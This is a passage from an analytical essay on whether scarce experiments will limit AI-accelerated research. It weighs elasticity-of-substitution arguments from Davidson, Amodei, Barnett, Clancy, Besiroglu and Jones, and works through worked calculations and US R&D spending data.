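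He also points out that the number of experiments can grow. When AI algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Most laboratory sciences have no equivalent; a better theory of cell division, for example, doesn't make cells divide faster.

Davidson's best guess is that σ for AI research as a whole lies between about 0.83 and 1. He works backwards from a maximum speed of software progress. If economists' estimates of σ for other industries applied to AI research, a fixed stock of chips would cap software progress at somewhere between 2 and 100 times today's speed, even with unlimited superintelligent researchers. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and has some doubts about one below 30, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant thinking. If thinking and computing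 have equal weight in the CES formula, a cap of about 30 corresponds to σ of 0.83. But if thinking has a weight of 0.3, the same σ gives a cap of only 6. The range therefore depends on his judgement about the maximum speed and on an assumed weight, and no one has measured either.

He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a software intelligence explosion despite the shortage of chips. He defines this as software gains within a single year equivalent to at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute.

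### Reorganising research in days or weeks

Davidson also relies on Charles Jones's argument, in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions* (2003), that the elasticity can rise to 1 in the long run as producers discover new techniques.

Davidson applies this to a sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers. At first they would hardly speed up progress, because existing AI research methods need a lot of computing power for each idea. That limit would disappear once they worked out methods that suit abundant thinking. In the wider economy such a change takes years or decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks.

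He gives little support for that timing beyond the speed at which AI systems think. In Jones's model, new techniques arrive at a steady rate without requiring experiments. But a new research method usually has to be tested on real problems, and if the test takes a month of computing time, faster thinking won't shorten it.

Techniques suited to extreme mixes of inputs are also rare in the model. With the values Jones uses in his 100-year simulation, techniques suited to at least ten times as much capital per worker are 100,000 times rarer. AI researchers could search far more candidates than people can, but only if they can recognise a good method mostly by thinking.

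### Biology and the returns to intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), makes a related argument about an experiment-intensive field. He lists factors that limit what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaotic systems, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. He argues that these factors greatly limit AI at first, but that intelligence increasingly "routes around" most of them. For example, AI could learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or design better instruments for collecting data.

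Amodei predicts that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks the supply of talented researchers limits these discoveries more than the supply of experiments does. The same few people often make several of them, many began as small projects with little money, and some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. Many of these discoveries are also independent of one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel.

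These examples suggest that good ideas were scarce in the past, but they are weaker evidence that ideas would still be the limit after AI had supplied a thousand times as many. Amodei accepts that experiments still set a minimum time for progress. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments and learn from each round, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

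*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats Amodei's forecast as a case of Amdahl's law. If 90 per cent of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up and 10 per cent is insight that has to come in sequence, research can go at most ten times as fast. That matches his main forecast, but a hard limit of ten would rule out the 1,000 years of progress he is willing to consider. He also expects the delays to come mainly from experiments rather than insight.

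A tenfold speed-up would require thinking to substitute fairly easily for experiments. In a field with a cognition share of 0.3 and a fixed number of experiments, the maximum speed-up reaches tenfold only if σ is about 0.87 or higher. A lower σ would be enough if AI-designed instruments made experiments cheaper and more numerous. Amodei's argument doesn't require any effort to move out of biology, so it can hold even if ε is low.

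### Remote and in-person work across the economy

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, asked what would happen to the US economy if AI could do all the work that people can do from home with a computer. He used GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34 per cent of them as remote. He then put remote and in-person work into a CES function and looked for evidence on the elasticity of substitution between them.

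Barnett's main evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of US workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9 per cent between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and much of that drop may have come from people who stopped working. Fitting the CES function to these data gives an elasticity of 12.9, though Barnett warns readers not to take this figure too seriously. He also considers substitution between workers with and without a college education. A review of 682 estimates found that most lie between 1 and 3, but put the true value nearer 4 after correcting for publication bias. He uses 0.5, the elasticity between food and other goods, as a pessimistic lower bound.

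The current version of Barnett's article compares elasticities of 10 and 0.5. In both cases, AI increases the number of remote workers by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and half of the people it displaces move into in-person work. **Output grows more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10 and roughly doubles with an elasticity of 0.5.** Barnett considers the higher elasticity more likely. With the lower one, much of the gain comes from displaced workers taking in-person jobs. If none of them did, the formula gives an increase of only about 50 per cent.

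Critics of the estimate point out that the pandemic may show only that people could do many in-person jobs from home. Barnett acknowledges this reading and replies that the gains would still be very large, because AI could then take over a larger share of all work. But the gains would be much smaller than tenfold if the elasticity were low. If 60 per cent of work were remote and the elasticity were 0.5, output would rise at most about 4.4-fold, even if half of the displaced workers moved into in-person jobs.

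The estimates transfer poorly to research. Barnett's elasticity describes the whole economy. The figure for college-educated workers is weak evidence about replacing experiments with thought, because most laboratory scientists have degrees. His data also suggest that occupations differ less than one might expect. Although 34 per cent of tasks are remote, the five most important tasks are all remote in only about 13 per cent of occupations. Most jobs mix remote and non-remote work, which limits how much the economy can gain by shifting from one occupation to another.

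### Assumptions about elasticities and the spread of fields

The four arguments make different assumptions about substitution, and only MacAskill and Moorhouse's depends on progress shifting between scientific fields.

| | Within a field (σ) | Between fields or routes (ε) | Spread of fields or routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | No estimate; they assume an aggregate elasticity of 1 | High enough for fast fields to make up for slow ones; stated | Large; supported by examples |
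| Davidson | 0.83 to 1 for AI research; argued from judgements about top speed | Very high between routes to better AI; stated | Routes differ in their need for computing; stated |
| Amodei | Rises over time in biology; argued from past discoveries | Not needed | Not needed |
| Barnett | No separate estimate; 0.5 to 10 for the whole economy, argued from data | Included in the estimate for the whole economy | Not used, though his data on tasks bear on it |

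MacAskill and Moorhouse's average-of-fields argument could justify the aggregate elasticity that their growth model assumes, but they don't connect the two. Enough cognition could raise research effort 600-fold only if the aggregate elasticity is at least 0.84. If σ is 0.5 in every field, the weighted-average formula gives the ε needed to reach that threshold. In the example with mathematics and clinical medicine, it is about 1.4 if the two fields have equal budgets, and about 2.9 if mathematics receives a tenth of the money. These figures apply to the present mix of fields, and ε might have to be higher still if mathematics became less valuable as it grew more plentiful.

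## The case that experimental fields will still hold back the whole

Each new theorem may be worth less as mathematics grows. If so, rapid progress in thought-intensive fields would do little for research as a whole. Economists have debated the same problem for the entire economy, where AI may make some kinds of work almost free and leave others slow.

### Fast sectors that become cheap

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated whether AI that can do most human work would bring explosive growth. They defined this as at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, or roughly 20 per cent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu, an AI researcher, put the chance at 65 per cent, while Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, put it at 10 to 20 per cent.

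Clancy grants that some sectors may advance explosively because AI faces few obstacles there. But unless people want far more of what those sectors produce, he expects the output to become cheap and the sectors to shrink to a small part of the economy. Most spending then goes to the slow sectors, so their pace determines how fast the whole economy grows.

The effect can be large. Suppose mathematics receives a tenth of research spending and the cross-field elasticity ε is 0.5. If mathematics then becomes ten times as productive, its weight in overall progress falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even infinitely productive mathematics, with every other field unchanged, would raise overall progress by only 11 per cent.

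Clancy also uses a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which every invention requires a long list of tasks. If machines take over half the tasks and do them instantly, invention goes no faster, because the other half takes as long as before. It goes twice as fast only if the displaced people retrain and share the remaining tasks.

Besiroglu replies that output could still rise by one or two orders of magnitude if AI could do three quarters of all tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, the CES formula gives a 16-fold rise. Unlimited AI output on three quarters of the tasks raises total output fourfold, and moving everyone to the remaining quarter raises it fourfold again. In research, the second gain is possible only where the reassigned people and money can produce more experiments. A theorist can learn to run a laboratory, but extra staff won't make a disease progress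 faster in trial patients.

In another reply, Dominic Coey (2025) accepts that fast sectors will shrink, but points out that a sector's share falls because its output has become so abundant that the price has collapsed. Growth could therefore stagnate even though people are much richer than before. This is a good reason not to judge AI's benefits by the growth rate in any one year. But how much richer people become still depends on ε, and in the example above unlimited mathematics yields an 11 per cent improvement.

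Clancy's main evidence is that US growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year even though machines have been replacing human labour for more than a century. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines took over small pieces of production and required costly changes elsewhere, whereas AI could take over many tasks at once. The historical record can't settle this disagreement, since Clancy agrees that much faster automation, or complete automation, could make growth explode.

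Mathematics has since become the kind of sector Clancy described. DeBardeleben's list of 2026 results includes the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. It also includes ten results with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, but none of the eleven shortens a clinical trial.

### Effort aimed at the slow experiments

Besiroglu doubts that the slow sectors would stay slow. If AI does knowledge work cheaply but handles physical tasks badly, manufactured goods and buildings become relatively expensive. Investors then have good reason to direct money and AI effort toward automating manufacturing and construction. Clancy agrees that research follows such incentives, but says it always has. Over the past century, wages rose, spending on research grew and the rewards for automation increased, yet growth did not speed up.

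Besiroglu also thinks slow experiments could take less calendar time. Rocket engineers now launch a design, watch it blow up and launch a revised one the following year. With enough money, they could launch tens or hundreds of designs almost simultaneously. They couldn't use each result to improve the next design, but a large enough batch can often provide the same information.

When researchers run experiments in parallel, the number they need rises steeply with the time saved. Suppose answering a question takes ten yes-or-no experiments in a row, and each result determines which experiment comes next. Researchers could do two rounds at once by running the next experiment together with both of its possible successors. Each pair of rounds would take three experiments, so they would finish in half the time with 15 experiments instead of 10. Doing all ten rounds at once would take 1,023. Running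 experiments in parallel is therefore a good way to save some time where laboratories have spare capacity, but it helps little where capacity is the limit, as with beam time at a particle accelerator.

Besiroglu is more confident that researchers can design better experiments, because they rarely design them to yield as much information as possible. He also expects simulations to replace some experiments. Both changes would save experiments, but a field-level elasticity of 0.5 already allows for that. It is unclear whether the savings would continue after thinking became a thousand times more plentiful.

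Clancy considers these replies speculative. He expects obstacles to add up across the economy, with scarce materials in one sector, missing data in another, and regulation or waiting time elsewhere. He doesn't claim that any one of them would prevent explosive growth by itself, so his position is hard to refute with a single example of a faster experiment. It is also hard to test, because he doesn't estimate how much each obstacle matters.

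### Weak links between tasks

Charles Jones, who modelled production techniques as recipes, and Christopher Tonetti quantify a similar argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, output depends on many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Tasks are therefore strong complements, and the ones done worst limit total output. Within a task, however, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever costs less.

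A parcel company has to sort, load and deliver. Better sorting machines do little to make up for a shortage of drivers. But if a sorting machine becomes cheaper than a team of sorters, the company uses the machine for all the sorting.

Studies find that capital and labour substitute for each other more easily than tasks do, because firms respond to cheaper machines in two ways. They use more machines in tasks that are already automated, and they automate borderline tasks. Both responses raise the ratio of capital to labour, so the measured elasticity is higher than it would be with a fixed set of automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour, and treat them as upper limits on the task-level elasticity.

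Reallocating effort between research fields raises the aggregate elasticity in a similar way. But while parcels still get sorted when a machine takes over the sorting, medical research doesn't get done when effort moves from medicine to mathematics, so the gain depends on how far people accept theorems in its place.

Computers provide some evidence of complementarity. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as a chip in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as we would expect if the elasticity of substitution were below 1.

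Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive while everything else stayed the same. The ceiling formula for a single research field gives the answer if those tasks' share of costs replaces the cognition share and the task-level elasticity replaces σ. Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, and that work accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with an elasticity of 0.3. It would rise by 50 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5 and more than triple with 0.75, so the result is as sensitive to the elasticity as MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

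### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti use US history to estimate how much growth comes from automating more tasks rather than from improving the machines that already do them. They had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and label how automated each one was in each decade. By these labels, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

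They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at their actual pace. **At least 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears.** (Productivity here means output relative to combined capital and labour.) Machines would have become very good at a fixed third of tasks, and the other two thirds would have held output back. Capital's share of income, which actually rose to 42 per cent, would have fallen almost to zero.

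The 87 per cent figure for lost growth depends heavily on the labels. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity at a given task grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation spread at half the labelled pace, that minimum drops to 0.1 points, and they report no figure for lost growth in that case. The lost share also depends on the assumed elasticity. It is 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 per cent with 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell.

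For research, the 1950 scenario resembles a world where AI keeps improving at theory and analysis but never takes on laboratory work. It suggests that better thinking alone would soon give only modest returns, but that progress could continue if AI and robots kept taking over more experimental tasks.

### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti run the model forward under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In both, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation.

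| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in annual productivity growth | 3.6 percentage points | 9.5 percentage points |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030 and nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

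Even in the fast case, the explosion takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020. A later version of that case, in Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), reaches growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040.

The outcome eventually depends on the last few tasks. If 5 per cent of tasks always needed people, making the other 95 per cent infinitely productive would raise output only about 3.6-fold. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year. In the slow case, projected growth over the next 75 years is much the same whether or not such tasks exist.

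The slow case is also close to the threshold for explosive growth, which is 1 on Jones and Tonetti's index of how strongly ideas and automation reinforce each other. The index is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. A modest error in the inputs could therefore change the long-run outcome, although the first few decades would still be slow.

The weak links in this model are tasks that people do, and critics expect AI to take them over sooner. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), robots will match typical human workers at general labour around the end of this decade. The elasticity between tasks would then stop mattering much, because growth would no longer be limited by people, who improve slowly. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040.

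In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model, since investment can increase their number much faster than the human population grows. He also suggests that better machines could make people more productive at the tasks they still do.

These replies are convincing where a shortage of technicians holds up experiments, but less so where robots would face the same constraints as people, such as the time a cell culture takes to grow. Bayesian Investor also expects weak links to remain after 2030, but different ones, such as limits on energy.

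### Flexibility that runs out

Even a high aggregate elasticity today might not last. Barnett estimates for Epoch AI that automating remote work would enlarge the economy more than tenfold. The estimate assumes that the elasticity between remote and in-person work stays at 10 while remote work grows up to a thousandfold. A two-sector model shows how that assumption can fail.

In this model, accounting uses mostly remote work and bricklaying uses mostly in-person work. Each sector has its own elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work, and consumers have another between accounting and bricklaying. Accounting initially receives 34 per cent of spending. Remote work then grows a thousandfold while in-person work stays fixed, and workers can move freely between sectors. The table shows the results under four sets of assumptions. "In-person share" is in-person work's share of accounting's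 costs.

| In-person share | Elasticity within each sector | Elasticity between sectors | Aggregate elasticity at the start | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | About 300-fold |
| 1% | 0.25 | 10 | 9.56 | About 230-fold |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10 | 9.56 | More than 50-fold |
| 25% | 0.01 | 44 | 10.14 | 2.3-fold |

(Bricklaying mirrors accounting, so remote work accounts for 1 per cent of its costs in the top three rows and 25 per cent in the last.)

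An economist who measured the aggregate elasticity at the start would find about 10 in every case, so could not tell from it whether the gain would be 300-fold or 2.3-fold.

When the elasticity within each sector is 0.25, the aggregate elasticity falls as follows:

1. At the start, the two sectors use very different mixes of work, so the spread index is 0.96. Nearly all substitution happens between sectors, and the aggregate elasticity is close to 10.
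2. As remote work gets cheaper, consumers shift from bricklaying to accounting. After a tenfold increase in remote work, the aggregate elasticity is still 9.3.
3. After a hundredfold increase, bricklaying receives less than 2 per cent of spending. There is little left to shift, and the aggregate elasticity is down to about 5.4.
4. It drops below 1 after a little more than a 200-fold increase. By the time remote work has grown a thousandfold, almost all spending goes to accounting, the spread index is close to zero, and the aggregate elasticity is 0.25, the same as within accounting.

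With an elasticity of 0.25 within sectors, output can never grow more than about 270-fold, however much remote work is added.

The 50-fold and 2.3-fold cases differ mainly in how much in-person work accounting needs. Both have almost no flexibility within sectors, so accounting can grow only by drawing in-person workers away from bricklaying. If in-person work makes up 1 per cent of accounting's costs, accounting starts with about 0.5 per cent of all in-person workers and can grow about 190-fold before it has absorbed the rest. If the share is 25 per cent, accounting starts with about 15 per cent of them and can grow only about sevenfold. In both cases, the loss of bricklaying cancels roughly two thirds of the gain. Consumers' greater willingness to switch in the 2.3-fold case raises the starting elasticity to 10 but doesn't add in-person workers.

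### The same calculation for mathematics and medicine

The earlier example of mathematics and clinical medicine had equal budgets, a field-level elasticity of 0.5 and a cross-field elasticity of 2. Its aggregate elasticity starts at 1.06 but falls below 1 after thinking has grown a little over sixfold. A thousandfold increase in thinking makes research only about 19 times as fast, close to the ceiling of about 20. If the aggregate elasticity stayed at 1.06, the same increase would make research about 87 times as fast.

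Even that assumes that experimental resources can move freely. To reach the ceiling, 98 per cent of them would have to go to mathematics, and medicine would slow to about 3 per cent of its present pace. If equipment stays where it is, the ceiling depends on how the budget is divided:

| Share of research spending on mathematics | Ceiling if experimental resources can move | Ceiling if they stay in their fields |
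|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Few people would accept almost no medical research in exchange for more theorems, so an ε of 2 probably wouldn't hold over so large a shift. The lower ceilings, which assume medicine's equipment stays in place, are more realistic for the first few years. Reallocation still helps in all four cases, but most of the gain depends on moving experimental capacity, which is much harder than moving thinking.

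One good reply to this argument is that a distant ceiling may not matter in practice. In the accounting example, output grows more than 50-fold even with almost no flexibility within sectors, because accounting needs so little in-person work. Mathematics may likewise need very few experiments. But this reply requires a high elasticity of substitution between sectors. In later work on the US economy, Baqaee and Farhi assume that consumers substitute between industries with an elasticity of only 0.9.

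The other reply is that the elasticities within sectors may change too. Ben Golub, reviewing a model of AI and growth called GATE, criticises it for holding the complementarity between people and AI constant. AI systems that now make experienced workers more productive may later supervise or replace them. In research, new methods could raise σ and so raise the ceiling.

### New scarcities beside experiments

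In the argument so far, experiments have been the only scarce input. DeBardeleben expects cheap reasoning to leave science short of four things: good selection of questions, physical access to the world, validation of results, and institutional choice (accountable decisions about what to pursue). He calls this change in what is scarce the scarcity inversion.

DeBardeleben accepts that AI can improve selection and validation, but argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, or the authority to accept a risk on the public's behalf. This responds to the objection that AI should make selection and validation easy as well, because both rely on reasoning.

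**Selection.** In DeBardeleben's materials search, which narrows ten thousand candidates to two, the quality of the result depends on the choices made along the way. He cites a study by Pal and colleagues in which an AI system built a network of scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took the system farther from its starting point, though it kept finding new connections between concepts. At that stage, an experiment may be more useful than another round of thinking. In the working paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that people must still decide which hypothesis to test.

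Ranking proposals individually isn't enough either, because all the promising ones may rest on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben recommends reserving some instrument time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of a programme.

An experiment needs instrument time, a prepared specimen and often a safety review. Automated laboratories can speed up this work where specimens and procedures are standard. They help less with field campaigns, large facilities and one-off observations, some of which nobody can repeat.

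Before the materials programme can declare a success, its scientists must validate the result by connecting the measurements to calibration records, the history of each sample and the assumptions of the simulations. Computers can check many of the new proofs in mathematics, but DeBardeleben expects formalisation, review and absorption into the mathematical record to limit that field too as AI produces more results. If he is right, the fields that gain most from reallocation will also develop slow steps.

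The experiment that would teach scientists most may not be the one that matters most for an urgent project. AI can compare the two, but DeBardeleben argues that a person or institution must take responsibility for choosing between them.

DeBardeleben starts from the premise that reasoning is abundant and doesn't estimate how much any of the four constraints would slow research. The constraints differ in how easily people could relax them. A laboratory can let AI approve routine experiments without waiting for a committee, if it accepts the risk of more mistakes, but it still has to wait for the results of a test that takes five years.

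## How far fields differ in their need for experiments

Moving effort between fields can get more research out of scarce experiments only if some fields need far fewer experiments than others. Mathematics plainly needs fewer than cancer research. But the spread index χ also depends on how much money each field receives, and the fields that need the fewest experiments receive very little.

### What universities and companies spend

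The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, surveys American universities every year. Its *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population* puts their research spending at $117.6 billion in fiscal year 2024. The last column of the table below uses equipment costs from NCSES's *Imputed amounts for total and federally financed higher education R&D equipment expenditures*.

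| Field | Spending ($ billion) | Share of total | Equipment as a share of the field's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and statistics | 1.2 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Computer and information sciences | 4.0 | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Physics | 3.1 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Engineering | 19.3 | 16.4% | 5.6% |
| Life sciences | 66.8 | 56.8% | 2.2% |
| Health sciences (part of life sciences) | 38.5 | 32.8% | 1.3% |

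Health sciences receive 33 times as much money as mathematics and statistics.

Equipment costs are a poor guide to a field's need for experiments. Health researchers spend a smaller fraction of their money on equipment than mathematicians do, because a clinical trial mostly needs staff, patients and drugs. The mathematics figure is also uncertain, since NCSES had to estimate almost half of it for universities that reported only totals. Across all fields, NCSES reports that pay makes up 64 per cent of what universities spend on their own projects before overheads.

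Companies spend far more. They carried out $722 billion of research and development in the United States in 2023, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. They paid for $635 billion of that themselves. NCSES figures imply that about 66 per cent of this company-funded spending went on pay, including company shares given to staff. Materials took 6 per cent, and equipment and depreciation together took a little under 6 per cent.

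The remaining $86 billion is work that companies did for others, such as the US government. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company* splits its costs by industry:

| Industry | Pay, including shares | Materials | Equipment and depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishing | 78% | 10% | 2% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 78% | 2% | 4% |
| Computer systems design | 75% | 9% | 2% |
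| Pharmaceuticals | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Aerospace | 59% | 12% | 1% |
| Biotechnology research services | 44% | 8% | 2% |

The differences in pay are in the expected direction but modest. If pay represented cognition and all other spending represented experiments, the spread index across about twenty industry groups would be only 0.03.

That is probably too low, because pay covers the people who run experiments as well as the people who think. About a quarter of business research staff are technicians, and counting their wages as cognition makes experiment-intensive fields look more like thought-intensive ones than they are.

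### A rough spread index

A better index needs a measure of how much of each field's work is experimental. Fourie (2026) offers one possibility in *AI and the Research Team*, where he scored 120 article abstracts in each of 30 fields. An abstract got 0 for theory, simulation, software or existing data, 1 for laboratory, field or clinical work, and 0.5 for a mixture. Field averages run from 0 in algebra and theoretical computer science to above 0.9 in organic chemistry. Fields whose researchers could work from home average 0.13, and the rest average 0.73.

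Suppose these two averages are the shares of cost that go on experiments. Cognition shares are then 0.87 in thought-intensive fields and 0.27 in the others, close to the 0.9 and 0.3 in the invented example of mathematics and medicine. The calculation below also makes these assumptions:

- Within universities, mathematics, computer science and the social sciences are thought-intensive. All other science and engineering is experiment-intensive. Fields outside science and engineering, such as law and the humanities, are left out.
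- In business, software is thought-intensive and everything else is experiment-intensive.
- Business software research costs $100 billion, $200 billion or $300 billion a year. NCSES puts all business research outside manufacturing at $328 billion, which includes contract laboratories as well as software companies, so the top figure is probably too high.

The last column raises the cognition share of experiment-intensive fields to 0.5, because laboratory scientists also spend much of their time thinking.

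| Research included | Thought-intensive share of spending | Spread index | Spread index with the higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 8% | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Universities and business, $100 billion on software | 13% | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Universities and business, $200 billion on software | 25% | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Universities and business, $300 billion on software | 37% | 0.34 | 0.14 |

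For universities alone, the index is about 0.1, the same value Oberfield and Raval found among factories in one industry. Research fields differ more in their input mix than factories do, but the index stays small because so little money goes to the thought-intensive fields.

Including software makes a large difference. With a field-level elasticity of 0.5, thinking and experiments become substitutes in university research as a whole only if the cross-field elasticity ε is above about 4.5. Adding business research, including $200 billion of software, lowers that threshold to about 2.3. If laboratory scientists' cognition share is really 0.5, the thresholds rise to about 13 and 5, respectively.

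Whether software belongs in the calculation depends on what counts as overall progress. Development, such as turning known methods into products, accounts for 79 per cent of business R&D. A new feature in an accounting program adds to economic output but contributes little to science.

These figures are rough, because an article's type is only a weak guide to its cost and because they depend as much on the assumed shares as on the spending data. They still suggest that the index cannot be near 1. With cognition shares of 0.87 and 0.27, its maximum is 0.37, however the money is divided.

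### Benjamin Jones's model of a research field

A field's budget shows what its researchers buy today, but AI could change who or what does each task. Benjamin Jones models a research project as a long list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. His machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, so his division between people and machines differs from the one between thinking and experiments.

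Three things then determine how much AI speeds up a field:

- the share of tasks that machines can do,
- how productive machines are at those tasks, compared with people who cost the same,
- the strength of bottlenecks, meaning how far the tasks done badly hold back the whole project.

The third is an elasticity of substitution between tasks, and Jones mostly uses a value equivalent to 0.5.

In the short run, the gain from slightly better machines depends only on the share of research spending that goes to machines. Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its $1 million budget on machines. If machines become 1 per cent more productive, the laboratory can get the same work from them for about $3,300 less. Spread over all its tasks, that saving pays for about 0.33 per cent more research. Slightly changing the mix of tasks would add almost nothing if the mix was already the best available.

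Larger improvements speed up research by less than this rule suggests, because machines' share of spending falls as they improve. In the same laboratory, machines that are four times as productive speed up research by 44 per cent, and their share drops from 33 to 20 per cent. With machines a hundred times as productive, research goes about twice as fast and their share is below 5 per cent, so further improvement adds very little speed.

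Automating more tasks works differently, since it removes bottlenecks. Suppose machines do half the tasks but take only a third of the budget. With an elasticity of 0.5, that implies they are four times as cost-effective as people. If machines took over the remaining tasks and were equally cost-effective at those, research would go 2.25 times as fast. If they were no more cost-effective than people at the remaining tasks, automating those tasks would bring no gain.

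Research speeds up much more when AI takes over more human tasks and machines also become more productive than when only one of these happens. If AI took over 90 per cent of human tasks and all machines became infinitely productive, research could go 225 times as fast. If AI took over 25 per cent under the same assumption, research could go at most 4 times as fast. Jones calculates that a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of human research tasks, however capable it is.

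The limit of 225 holds only if telescopes and centrifuges also become infinitely productive. If half of machine spending goes to equipment that AI cannot improve, the limit drops to about 18.

Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, uses statistical software to illustrate how strong bottlenecks can be. A computer can run in seconds a regression that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times as fast since, though he admits that its progress is hard to measure. The example is also weaker evidence of bottlenecks than it looks, because calculation may never have been a large part of the cost of research. If a task takes 5 per cent of the budget and becomes 40 million times cheaper, the field speeds up only about 2.4-fold even with an elasticity of substitution of 1, which puts no ceiling on the speedup.

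AI researchers could measure the inputs more directly. Jones suggests benchmarks that break a research project into tasks and compare AI with people on each one. An early example, PaperBench, divided the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. The best AI system of early 2025 managed 21 per cent of the replication work. That score is out of date, but the method could be used in chemistry or medicine, where nobody has comparable figures.

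### From mathematics to cancer drugs, and the double bottleneck

Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. To develop a cancer drug, for example, researchers have to identify a harmful mutation, work out the structure and behaviour of the protein involved, and find a compound that disrupts it. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures, made one of these steps much faster, but the later steps still take as long as before.

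The rough cost shares above show how far fields might diverge. The table assumes a field-level elasticity of 0.5 and infinitely productive thinking.

| Experiments' share of cost | Ceiling with experiments fixed | Ceiling if the whole budget can buy experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 13% | 7.7 | 59 |
| 73% | 1.4 | 1.9 |

A field's ceiling therefore depends very heavily on whether its experiments cost 1 or 13 per cent of the budget, although the field would count as thought-intensive either way.

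Jones argues that the economy combines the results of different fields much as a project combines tasks. Slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields hold back overall progress, which he calls the double bottleneck. In human health, for example, someone cured of heart disease can still die of cancer or dementia.

If one field speeds up 59-fold and another 1.9-fold, and the two have equal weight, the simple average is about 30-fold. With a cross-field elasticity of 0.5, overall progress is only 3.6 times as fast. If the fast field has a weight of 8 per cent, as thought-intensive fields do in universities, overall progress is about twice as fast.

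The second bottleneck depends entirely on the cross-field elasticity. Jones models a single field and does not estimate this elasticity. He relies instead on evidence from the wider economy, where sectors that improve quickly tend to shrink as a share of spending.

Even modest gains in productivity growth would matter over time. If AI raised the annual rate from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent, living standards in 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times.

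### Fields that a computer can test from start to finish

A field can advance almost without experiments if a computer can both propose answers and check them. Proofs are the clearest case, because checking one in Lean needs no specimen, patient or instrument. Fourie notes that an AI system resolved an open problem posed by Paul Erdős this way in January 2026. Much of theoretical computer science is similar, because a claim about how fast an algorithm runs can be a theorem.

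Practical algorithms come close. A computer can test whether a new sorting program is correct and faster than the old one by running both. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent whose improvements cut the training time of a language model by 1 per cent.

Mathematics, statistics and computer science together receive only 4.4 per cent of university research money, and that includes work on robots, human users and large AI models, which a computer can't test cheaply.

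Other fields look thought-intensive because the experiments happen elsewhere or come later:

- **Astronomy** ranks ninth lowest of the 30 fields on Fourie's measure, just above economics. An article that analyses existing telescope data scores 0, but somebody had to build the telescope. Cheap thinking can get more out of the archive, though it can't show what no telescope has observed.
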